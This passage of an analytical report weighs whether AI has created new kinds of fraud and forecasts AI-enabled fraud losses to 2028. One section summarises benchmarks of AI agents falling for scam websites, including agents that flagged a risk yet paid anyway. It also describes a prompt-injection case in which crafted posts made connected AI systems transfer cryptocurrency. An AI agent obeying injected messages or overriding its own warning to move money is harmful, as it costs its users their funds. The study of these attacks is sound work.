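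| 5 | Consumer Federation of America | That unreported fraud is probably several times reported fraud | A separate estimate for AI |
| 6 | BioCatch and TRM Labs | That attempts and AI use are probably rising | How much more money offenders steal |

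## Has AI created new kinds of fraud?

Official statistics use fraud categories that predate generative AI, so a new kind of fraud could be growing inside one of them unnoticed. To find one, we have to compare individual cases with earlier frauds.

### A test of novelty

Almost any fraud looks new if one describes it in enough detail. A more useful test asks three questions:

- Does the offender deceive someone, or something, that offenders could not deceive before?
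- Does the offender take something that nobody could steal before?
- Does the money reach the offender by a new route?

A fraud is new in kind if any answer is yes and the case has no close counterpart from before AI. If every answer is no, AI has only given offenders a new way to do a known step. The definition in the first section also included the false belief a fraud relies on. This test leaves it out because the stories offenders tell change constantly. For example, a fake investment in an AI trading program is the same kind of fraud as a fake investment in a gold mine.

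None of the possible new frauds below involves stealing a new kind of property or needs a payment route that did not exist before AI. Access to AI models, which a stolen key provided in one of Anthropic's cases, comes closest to a new kind of property, but thieves were already stealing phone calls and computing time. Whether each fraud counts as new therefore depends on who or what the offender deceives.

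| Candidate | Who or what the offender deceives | Verdict | Recorded losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices in family-emergency calls | A relative | Known fraud | Small, as far as anyone has counted |
| Deepfake executives | An employee | Known fraud | Over $100 million, partly alleged |
| Deepfakes and generated documents in identity checks | A bank or other company | Known fraud | No reliable total |
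| AI-generated music with fake listeners | A streaming service | Known fraud | Over $10 million alleged in one case |
| Scam websites visited by AI agents | An agent, with a trick that also works on people | Borderline | Demonstrations only |
| Messages that only an AI agent would obey | An agent | New kind | $200,000 at most, mostly returned |
| Fully automated fraud | The usual victims | Known fraud | No documented case |

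### Cloned voices and fake executives

Callers who posed as a relative in trouble used to rely on crying, a bad connection and the victim's panic to disguise their voices. Voice cloning makes the impersonation more convincing, but the callers still target the same kinds of victims and ask for the same kinds of payment.

As the previous section showed, the FBI has recorded very small losses from these scams. The share that involved AI is unknown because victims can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a person doing a good impression.

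Scammers using deepfakes of executives have stolen much more. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup joined a video call with a fake version of its chief financial officer, and scammers stole about A$40 million (roughly US$25 million). Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) describes this theft and a larger case involving A$190 million.

In the larger case, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment in November 2026 accusing three men of taking about US$129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026 (US Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) The men are awaiting extradition from Spain and Britain, and lawyers for one of them deny the charges (Heaton, *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, 2026).

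Prosecutors say the scheme usually began when a fake chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential deal. The employee then had to contact a fake lawyer, supposedly from a major international firm. The money went to an account the group controlled, and the group then converted it into cryptocurrency.

Much of this fraud did not need AI. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an approach to a New York investment bank that started with an email and a nondisclosure agreement. According to Brinsa, the fake lawyer had a handwritten script that included an answer for employees who asked whether anyone else had signed. One employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. Heaton argues that the fraud worked because companies accepted a convincing voice as authorisation for a payment, and that the second voice was there to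 discourage checks.

The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies. Five of the reported losses range from $2.7 million to $11.6 million and average $5.8 million. If that average held for all victims, about 22 companies paid, or roughly one in a hundred if there were 2,000 targets. The true number is probably higher, because news reports tend to pick out large losses and the typical loss was probably smaller.

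Losses on this scale are not new. Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, reports that about ten years ago criminals posing as a supplier by email took nearly $100 million from one company, which had recovered $74 million by the time US authorities sued for the rest. The US Department of Justice has reported 25 convictions in a $215 million business email compromise scheme that targeted 1,000 victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ghanaian Nationals Extradited for Roles in $100M Romance and Wire Fraud Ring* describes another group accused of stealing over $100 million. None of these accounts mentions AI.

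Impersonating an executive in person or on video is not new either. The US Department of Justice charged one man with posing as senior leaders of investment firms from May 2021 to February 2023 and directing companies they owned to send him over $1 million. In the mid-2010s, a gang impersonated the French defence minister, sometimes wearing a silicone mask on video calls, and took more than €50 million. Deepfake software serves the same purpose as the mask, but it can imitate anyone and costs less to reuse.

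Spread evenly over three years, the $129 million is $43 million a year. That is more than the $30 million in AI-tagged business email compromise that the FBI counted for all of 2025, so either the tag misses some large cases or some victims did not report to the FBI. The $43 million is still only 1.4% of the $3.05 billion that people reported losing to business email compromise that year, but a few more cases of this size could raise that share considerably. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a bank had lost nearly €100 million because its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer.

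### Identity checks

Before AI, offenders opened bank accounts with forged or stolen documents, or with synthetic identities that combined real details, such as a stolen social security number, with an invented name. They could also pay someone to appear on camera. Generative AI produces the documents and faces more cheaply, but the bank is still deceived about who its customer is.

The change could still affect the use of money mules. A hired person can open only so many accounts before a bank recognises their face, but an offender can generate a new face for every application. Comparing faces across accounts would then give banks much less protection. They could respond by reading the digitally signed chip in a passport, which a convincing picture of the passport does not reproduce.

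There is little evidence about how often fraudsters open accounts with AI-generated documents. AI rarely came up in Dread's forged-identity communities, and the main fraud statistics do not separate these accounts from those opened with ordinary forgeries.

### Music that nobody listens to

Streaming services generally pay musicians from a shared pool, roughly in proportion to how many plays their songs get. Anyone who uses software to play their own songs around the clock therefore takes money from other musicians.

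A 2024 US indictment describes an alleged music streaming fraud that began in 2017. The alleged organiser calculated that his automated accounts could play 661,440 songs a day, which at half a cent per play would earn about $1.2 million a year. Spread over a thousand unknown songs, that would be more than 600 daily plays per song, which a streaming service might well notice, but over 100,000 songs it would be fewer than seven. Prosecutors say that he began obtaining AI-generated songs in 2018, eventually hundreds of thousands of them, and took more than $10 million in all. The fraud already existed, and AI solved its shortage of songs years before ChatGPT was released.

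The streaming service Deezer (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. Fraudulent streams of these tracks are therefore at most about 2.6% of all streams on Deezer.

The 85% figure is high partly because few people listen to this music, which Deezer keeps out of its recommendations. If more real listeners played AI music, the percentage would fall even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. The number of uploads is an even worse measure of the money lost, for much the same reason that the number of spam messages was a poor one.

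### Fraud against AI agents

People have begun to let AI agents shop and pay for them, so an offender may now have to convince a program instead of a person. Deceiving a machine is not new. Someone who types in a stolen card number deceives a payment system, and Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to machines. But a payment system mostly runs fixed checks, such as whether the card is valid, while an agent has to judge whether an offer makes sense, which used to be a person's job.

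In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI agents fall for scams. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. No real money moved. Agents built on six AI models made the payment, or did whatever else the scam required, at rates ranging from 11% of attempts with GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents completed 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

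When asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the models identified 97% of the scams, and 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. In 45% of the attempts where an agent went ahead, it had already mentioned a specific risk. Agents that raised a concern but still went ahead mostly gave the user's request as their reason. In three of the models, adding a one-sentence warning to the request cut the share of successful scams by 24 percentage points and the share of tasks completed on legitimate sites by 3 points.

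These rates can't be used to forecast losses. Nobody tested people on the same tasks, so we don't know whether agents are better or worse than their owners at avoiding scams. The agents also started on the scam site, whereas a real offender has to attract them to it. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues made sure every site showed a sign of fraud before the final step, and had to add one to about half of them. Outside the experiment, a fake shop may look fine until the goods fail to arrive.

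In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), Chen, Hsieh and Fu, who work for a company in the agent-payment business, had 12 models buy from simulated sellers. Nine fell for a seller's trap at least once in 80 tasks. Repeat charges and prices above the list price made up 79% of these incidents, and dishonest suppliers try both on careless companies too.

Most of the tricks in both experiments could also have worked on a person. Someone who sends a human assistant to a dishonest shop loses money in much the same way, so this is a borderline candidate for a new kind of fraud. Fraud that relies on a message only software would obey is a stronger candidate.

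One such case has caused a recorded loss. In May 2026, someone used crafted messages on X to make two connected AI systems, Grok and Bankrbot, transfer cryptocurrency tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The AI Incident Database also lists it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80% of the money was returned and the rest is in dispute, so the lasting loss may be $40,000 or less.

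The software had permission to make transfers, and the offender got it to misuse that permission by sending it misleading messages. This could be called hacking, because it exploited a weakness in software, but it is closer to tricking an employee than to breaking into a bank. A human employee, however, would hardly have taken these messages as an order to pay. The weak form of the continuity thesis is therefore false if taken literally, although the exception amounts to only about a hundred-thousandth of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

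Another incident is weaker evidence of a new kind of fraud. In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of one token after the stranger asked for a small sum to treat a sick uncle. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) puts the value at about $442,000, but adds that the recipient got only about $40,000 for the part they sold. The plea for a sick relative is an old trick, and the size of the loss seems to have been an accident. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that a software error made the transfer a thousand times larger than intended.

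The recorded losses may be small only because few agents control money yet. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that data on incidents involving such agents is limited because the field is new. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that shopping agents often cannot tell fake stores from real ones. A group of banks has warned that these agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The group includes NatWest and Bank of America (The News International, 2026, *Banks raise red flags over AI shopping bots and scam risks*).

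If agents come to handle a lot of spending, fraud against them could grow in an unfamiliar way, because millions of people may use the same model. A trick that works on one agent will often work on many others, and an offender can test it in private first. People vary much more, which is one reason mass frauds succeed with so few of those they reach. But the similarity between agents also helps defenders, because the company behind a model can fix a weakness for all its users at once.

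It is also unclear who would bear the losses when an agent buys something its user never approved. Google's system for agent payments records what each party to a purchase saw, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that this record does not settle the question. If banks can treat such purchases as authorised by the customer, they will have less reason to look for suspicious ones.

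### Fully automated fraud

Offenders have automated many parts of fraud, including some conversations with victims and the theft of login tokens. But neither the AI companies nor the studies of forums have described an operation in which software finds victims, wins their trust, collects their money and launders it without human help. If the indictment is right, even the $129 million scheme was labour-intensive. Information Age reports that one of the men posed as the lawyers himself and another boasted of having laundered money since 1994.

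Fully automated fraud would still not be a new kind of fraud by this test, because it would take the same money from the same people. But automation would change who could run it and how many victims they could handle, which leads to the most serious objection to the test.

### When a change in cost becomes a change in kind

Offenders target some people only because fraud has become cheaper, and it is little comfort to those people that the fraud is of a familiar kind. On this view, a large enough drop in the cost of a crime makes it a new kind of crime, and ransomware is the best historical example.

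The first known ransomware, the AIDS Trojan of 1989, arrived on floppy disks and displayed a demand for $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama. Later offenders asked for prepaid vouchers, which suited demands of a few hundred dollars from home users. Bitcoin let them demand almost any amount from anyone in the world, and no bank could reverse the payments. Gangs began demanding millions from companies and hospitals, and by Chainalysis's count, victims paid more than $1 billion in 2023. The basic crime was the same as in 1989, but nobody could have predicted how large it would become from the years when victims paid by post or voucher.

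The novelty test does identify this change, because Bitcoin was a new way to get paid. It also suggests why the change mattered so much, since getting paid was the step that had held ransomware back. Spam made messages almost free but hardly lowered the cost of a sale, because reaching people had not been the main difficulty. The effect of a fall in cost therefore depends less on its size than on whether it removes the main obstacle.

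By that standard, the objection is strongest for frauds that need weeks of conversation and end in a cryptocurrency payment, because labour is one of their main remaining costs and AI reduces it. The comparison with Bitcoin is imperfect, though. Before Bitcoin, ransomware gangs had no good way to collect millions from a hospital, whereas scam compounds already use forced labour to hold these conversations on a huge scale. AI would have to make the conversations much cheaper than forced labour does to have a similar effect.

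The history of ransomware is also a reason to wait before judging whether AI has created new kinds of fraud. Bitcoin launched in January 2009, but CryptoLocker did not appear until September 2013, and demands for millions of dollars became common only some years later. Four years after its launch, a point ChatGPT reached in November 2026, Bitcoin had not yet had much effect on ransomware.

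## Forecasting AI-enabled fraud from past tools

Online fraud was growing quickly long before generative AI, so a forecast of what AI will add has to begin with that growth.

### Losses since 2014

The table below shows the losses people reported to the FBI each year alongside estimates from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, whose interviewers ask people about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they reported them. The US totals for 2014 and from 2020 onwards come from the FBI. Those for 2015, 2017 and 2019 come from accounts of FBI reports by CDSA (2020), The Washington Times (2019) and SecurityWeek. The FBI's *2016 Internet Crime Report* put that year's losses at just over $1.3 billion, but the table uses about $1.45 billion, the figure implied by five-year totals in the *2018 Internet Crime Report* and *2020 Internet Crime Report*.

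| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Growth | Frauds in England and Wales (year to March) | Tools spreading at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.80 billion | | | Phishing kits already common |
| 2015 | $1.1 billion | 37% | | |
| 2016 | $1.45 billion | 32% | | |
| 2017 | $1.42 billion | −2% | 3.4 million | |
| 2018 | $2.71 billion | 91% | | |
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | 29% | | |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 20% | | |
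| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | | LabHost opens; cryptocurrency investment fraud grows |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | | Cryptocurrency investment losses nearly triple; ChatGPT appears in November |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | | Tycoon 2FA opens |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | 3.2 million | |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | 4.2 million | AI writes about half of spam |
| 2026 | not yet published | | 4.5 million (year to June) | AI coding assistants spread on crime forums |

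US losses grew by about 38% a year from 2015 to 2022 and by 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, so percentage growth did not accelerate after ChatGPT's release. At the earlier rate, losses would have reached about $27 billion in 2025. In dollars, growth has not slowed, and the rise of $4.3 billion in 2025 was the largest so far.

The series contains jumps, but they came before generative AI. Losses from business email compromise rose from over $360 million in 2016 to over $1.2 billion in 2018, about two-thirds of the total increase between those years. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounts for about half of the increase in 2022. In both cases, offenders had found a way to get large payments out of each victim. The spread of phishing kits is hard to see in the totals, partly because kits were common before the series began and partly because people whose card details are stolen often complain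 to their bank rather than the FBI.

From 2015 to 2020, the number of complaints nearly tripled, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $3,800 to $5,300. From 2020 to 2025, complaints rose by only 27%, while the average loss nearly quadrupled to $20,700. A tool that mainly helps offenders reach more people should increase the number of complaints, so such a tool doesn't seem to explain most of the recent growth in losses.

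Changes in reporting can explain only part of the long rise. The FBI's report for 2016 estimated that 15% of US fraud victims told law enforcement. If every victim now did so, reports would be less than seven times as common, but losses in 2025 were 19 times those of 2015. (The 15% refers to victims, and people with large losses may always have been likelier to complain, so even sevenfold is probably too generous.)

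By contrast, the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, estimates from its survey that frauds rose 34% in the roughly nine years to June 2026, or about 3% a year. Nearly all of that increase was recent. The ONS's count for the year to March 2024 was slightly below the 2017 figure, then rose 31% in a single year and has risen further since.

This is the closest thing to a visible break since generative AI arrived, and it matters even though the American totals look smooth. But it is weak evidence about AI, because the latest rise came from bank and credit account fraud, which includes the misuse of stolen card details. Services like Darcula, which collect card details by text message, explain that rise at least as well as AI does. The harm also rose less than the number of frauds. Of about 3 million frauds that involved a loss in the year to March 2025, banks and others fully reimbursed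 the victim in 2.1 million.

### Scoring the forecasts

The most quoted forecast of AI fraud comes from Deloitte, a consulting and accounting firm, which predicted in 2024 that generative AI "could enable" US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Biometric Update was wrong to report this as a forecast of fraud powered by generative AI. The 2023 figure equals 98% of the $12.5 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI that year from internet crime of every kind, nearly all of which had nothing to do with AI.

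Deloitte scored each of the FBI's 26 crime types for exposure to generative AI, then assigned each a growth rate under conservative, base and aggressive assumptions. It based these rates on historical trends and its specialists' opinions. Deloitte says the total would grow 32% a year, but its starting and ending figures imply 34%.

| Forecast | Implied losses in 2025 | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
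| Deloitte, $40 billion by 2027 | $22.2 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Deloitte, conservative case, about $22 billion by 2027 | $16.5 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Deloitte, email fraud in the aggressive case, $11.5 billion by 2027 | $5.8 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Growth from 2015 to 2023 continues, with no allowance for AI | $23.0 billion | $20.9 billion |

Deloitte's forecast of total losses has done well so far. Losses in 2025 were 6% below the path to $40 billion, and the conservative case was clearly too low. But extending the past trend without considering AI would have worked almost as well. From any starting year between 2014 and 2021, average growth up to 2023 was at least as fast as the growth Deloitte predicted. Its forecast therefore included no visible extra effect of AI, and its success is not evidence that AI drove the losses.

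Deloitte's forecast for email fraud is a better test, because Deloitte specified which crime AI would transform. Reported losses from business email compromise were about half of what the aggressive scenario implied, and they would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach $11.5 billion. According to the FBI, they rose 3% between 2023 and 2025, while losses from investment fraud rose 89% and those from technical support fraud rose 131%. At least in this scenario, Deloitte roughly predicted the total but misjudged where the growth would come from.

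Other predictions are harder to score because they don't forecast losses. The World Economic Forum's forecast about fraud and ransomware was about executives' worries. Reported losses from fraud were already more than 500 times those from ransomware in 2025, although the FBI's ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repairs. The FBI's chapter on AI describes how offenders could use it.

### What a cheaper step is worth

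To go beyond extending the trend, one needs an estimate of what AI does to a fraud operation. Suppose that an operation spends $100 a week, of which $30 goes on work that AI can do, and AI makes this work ten times cheaper. The same week's work now costs $73, so $100 buys 1.37 times as much. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the costs *k* times cheaper, output on the same budget rises by a factor of

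*1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)*.

With *s* at 0.8 and *k* still at 10, the factor is 3.6. Even if AI did its part for free, output could grow by a factor of only 1.43 in the first case and 5 in the second, because the other costs remain.

Output here means attempts, and spam showed that many more attempts can bring few extra sales. A usable model has to account for what happens to those attempts.

The table applies the formula to two contrasting frauds, based on how offenders were using AI around 2025. Each entry is a central value followed by a range.

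| Factor | Bulk phishing | Romance-baiting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs that AI reduces (*s*) | 0.2 (0.1–0.3) | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) |
| How much cheaper that share becomes (*k*) | 10 | 2 (1.5–3) |
| Output on the same budget | 1.22 (1.10–1.37) | 1.33 (1.11–2.14) |
| Successful deceptions per attempt, compared with before | 1.2 (1.0–1.7) | 1.1 (1.0–1.5) |
| Share of the extra deceptions left after saturation | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) |
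| Share of those that offenders can cash out | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 0.9 (0.7–1.0) |
| Share of the trade using AI this way | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) | 0.8 (0.6–1.0) |
| **Rise in losses** | **8% (under 1% to 77%)** | **17% (1% to 199%)** |

For phishing, multiplying the output factor of 1.22 by the factor of 1.2 for deceptions per attempt gives 1.46, or 46% more deceptions. Half of that increase survives saturation, half of what survives leads to money, and 70% of the trade uses AI, which leaves 8%. The ends of the ranges assume that every factor is low or high at once, so the true figure is unlikely to be near either end.

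The evidence behind these values is uneven. Phishing's success rate per attempt has the best support, from the German university trial. In that trial, AI did not raise the success rate of generic emails, and it less than doubled the rate for personalised ones among comparable people. The share of the trade using AI has some support from Barracuda's spam sample and from the scam insiders, who all used ChatGPT daily.

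The cost shares are guesses that the evidence only loosely constrains. Most staff in the Myanmar scam division worked on winning victims' trust, which suggests a high *s* for romance-baiting. But gangs also pay for accounts, guards, buildings and laundering, and the source gives no spending figures. *k* is also a guess, and it is low for romance-baiting because most insiders used AI to draft and translate while a worker still ran the conversation.

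Herley's model helps estimate saturation. In the earlier example, a million people have replied and one in a thousand of them would pay. If the offender starts a third more conversations with them, the number of victims rises by only about an eighth, because the offender had already picked the best prospects. That is about 0.4 times the increase that proportional growth would bring. Gangs that use AI to work in a new language can do much better, since nobody has yet picked out the best prospects there. The central value of 0.5 is a compromise between these two cases. The cash-out values reflect the earlier finding that getting paid limits phishing far more than cryptocurrency fraud, but their exact sizes are guesses.

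The model also assumes that offenders' spending stays the same. This is probably its weakest assumption, because a more profitable fraud attracts money and newcomers. If spending on romance-baiting rose by half, the central estimate would go from 17% to 43%.

Defenders can offset some of this. If banks and platforms used AI to cut all losses by 10%, the 8% rise in phishing losses would become a fall of about 3%, and the rise in romance-baiting losses would shrink to 5%. But when the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen transfers, the share of the money they froze fell from 82% in 2020 to 66% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. The cases have probably become harder, because the FBI took on more international transfers in 2024 and account takeovers now scatter money across dozens of accounts. The fall doesn't show that banks have become worse at freezing money, but it gives no reason to assume a large improvement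 either.

Reported phishing losses do not fit the model. They rose from $19 million in 2023 to $216 million in 2025, an elevenfold increase that is far outside the range above, although complaints fell by 36%. This increase probably does not reflect what happens to phishing victims generally. If it did, the model would be badly wrong. Losses in this category had fallen by two-thirds between 2020, when they were over $54 million, and 2023. The category also covers only 1% of all losses, because the FBI files most thefts that begin with a phishing email under other headings. Another large rise would still need an explanation.

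### Forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Cryptocurrency investment fraud, the FBI category closest to romance-baiting, cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. If AI raised these losses by 17%, it would have added about $1 billion. If it also raised losses by around 7% for business email compromise, technical support scams and other frauds that rely on persuasion, the total added would be about $1.5 billion, or 7% of all reported losses.

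The forecasts below are for losses reported to the FBI, which usually publishes each year's figures the following April. Each range should contain the true figure with 80% probability.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reported losses | $20.9 billion | $25.5 billion (21.5–30.5) | $30.5 billion (23–40) | $36 billion (25–52) |
| AI-tagged loss | $0.89 billion | $1.8 billion (1.1–3.5) | $3.1 billion (1.3–7) | $4.7 billion (1.5–12) |
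| Added loss | $1.5 billion (0.3–5), estimated | $2.2 billion (0.4–7) | $3.3 billion (0.5–11) | $5 billion (0.6–17) |

The forecast for the total assumes growth of 22%, 20% and 18%, a little slower than in recent years, because growth has tended to slow as the total has risen. The ranges are somewhat narrower than the variation in the whole series would suggest, because much of that variation comes from 2017 and 2018, when the total was small enough for one type of fraud to double it.

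Added loss grows faster than the total because AI will probably take over more of the conversation with victims. If services built with the coding assistants of early 2026 spread as quickly as earlier crime services, which took two years, they could be in wide use by early 2028. If AI made the tasks behind 80% of a romance-baiting operation's costs ten times cheaper, and the other factors stayed at their central values, losses from this fraud would roughly double. They would rise by about half if gangs kept competing for the same victims. The forecast for 2028 assumes that only part of the industry cuts its costs this much.

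Added loss here means what offenders' use of AI adds, without subtracting what defenders' AI prevents. Nobody will publish a figure to score it against, so readers should trust this row least. The following predictions are easier to check:

- There is a 92% chance that total reported losses for 2026 exceed those for 2025. They have fallen only once since 2014, and then by about 2%.
- There is a 10% chance that the total for 2027 reaches Deloitte's $40 billion. That would take growth of 38% a year for two years.
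- There is a 1% chance that business email compromise reaches $11.5 billion in 2027.
- There is roughly a one in six chance that total losses grow by more than 50% in at least one of the three years. This happened in 2018 and 2021.
- There is a 50% chance that AI-tagged loss for 2026 is at least double the 2025 figure, and a 95% chance that it rises.
- There is a 45% chance that the Crime Survey for England and Wales estimates more than 5 million frauds for the year to June 2028.

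### Why AI-tagged losses could soar without more fraud

AI-tagged loss depends on how many victims think to mention AI. Suppose that offenders consistently use AI in half of all fraud by value. If victims who account for 8% of the losses from that fraud mention AI in one year, and 16% in the next, tagged losses double although offenders use AI no more than before. If total fraud also grows by 22%, tagged losses rise 2.4-fold.

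A change of this size would not be surprising, because the FBI and the press have publicised the first AI figures, banks are warning customers about deepfakes, and many people now use chatbots. The forecast above assumes that the AI-tagged share of losses rises from 4.3% in 2025 to about 7% in 2026 and 13% in 2028, mostly because victims mention AI more often.

Administrative changes can have the same effect. In 2024, the FBI described its cryptocurrency tag as a descriptor that it uses only for tracking and that people can select only after choosing a type of crime. If the AI tag works the same way, rewording a question on the complaint form could suddenly raise or lower the count. The US government's decision to call AI "super intelligence" might also change the count if the new term appears on the form and confuses people.

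In Britain, for example, the number of fraud reports that UK Finance passed to the national reporting service rose 79% in the year to June 2026, to around 1 million. The ONS attributes the increase mainly to more engagement with UK Finance's members. The survey's estimate of fraud rose 11% over the same period.

To separate real growth in AI fraud from more frequent labelling of fraud as AI-enabled, the FBI could take a fixed sample of complaints each year and have investigators look for signs of AI use, whether or not the victim mentioned it. Without a check like this, readers will learn little about how much more money people lost from a headline that AI fraud has tripled.

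### Where the comparison with older tools could fail

Botnets and phishing kits kept doing much the same job, whereas AI models improve every few months. According to the formula, if AI affects only 30% of an operation's costs, making that part a hundred times cheaper instead of ten raises output only from 1.37 to 1.42 times the original. But if better models can take over work they could not do before, raising *s* from 0.3 to 0.8, output rises to 3.6 times the original even if the affected work becomes only ten times cheaper. Cheaper AI is therefore much less worrying than AI that can run accounts, supervise mules and decide which victims to pursue. The older tools are no guide to how soon that might happen, because none of them came to automate the next step in the chain.

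AI may also help with several steps at once. In the phishing model, better persuasion raises losses by just 8%, because offenders can cash out only half of the extra deceptions that survive saturation. If AI also helped them recruit enough mules to cash out 90%, losses would rise by 15%, which is still modest but nearly double. Forecasts made one step at a time will miss such combinations.

Some early evidence comes from identity checks, where AI could make it easier for fraudsters to open accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that members of Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, filed a record 220,000 cases in the first half of the year. Identity fraud rose 9%, but filings for false identities fell 35%, mainly in banking and telecoms. If fraudsters were using AI-generated identities at British banks in large numbers, one would expect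 those filings to rise, unless the banks no longer detect them. Cifas says concern about synthetic identities is growing.

Forecasts based on older crime tools could overstate AI-enabled fraud, because defenders now have AI as well as spam filters and blacklists, and the largest defenders have far more data and money than any gang. But defenders can use AI only where they are involved. A bank that sees a suspicious transfer can stop it, but nobody is watching a private conversation on a messaging app, and a victim who trusts the scammer may ignore a correct warning.

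Finally, fraud that relies on ordinary chatbots leaves no server records like Cutwail's or LabHost's. Even if past tools are a good guide to AI's effect, we may therefore be unable to tell in 2028 whether the forecast of added loss was right.

### What should change the forecast

Some observations would justify revising the forecast before the totals are conclusive. The thresholds are judgements, chosen so that ordinary year-to-year variation would rarely cross them.

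| Observation | How to revise |
|---|---|
| Many victims lose $50 to $100 after weeks of personal conversation | Double the 2028 estimate of added loss, because software has replaced paid or forced labour |
| Scam compounds recruit far fewer people to type to victims while losses keep rising | The same |
| Business email compromise exceeds $4.5 billion in 2026 or 2027 | Raise the effect of AI on persuasion, which bank controls have so far hidden or prevented |
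| Complaints to the FBI rise more than 30% in a year and the average loss falls | Raise the estimate of how many new victims AI lets offenders reach, after checking for changes in reporting |
| Offenders sell, and buyers praise, software that runs mule accounts without supervision | Raise the cash-out values, especially for phishing |
| Scams traced before and after they first pay an AI vendor grow no faster than similar scams that don't buy AI | Cut added loss by at least half |
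| Total reported losses grow less than 10% a year for two years | Lower the forecast for the total, and look for a defence that is working |

The list excludes fast growth in total losses because losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022 with almost no help from generative AI. Another rise that fast would be evidence of AI's involvement only if the growth were concentrated in frauds that need long conversations and no new payment method had appeared at the same time.
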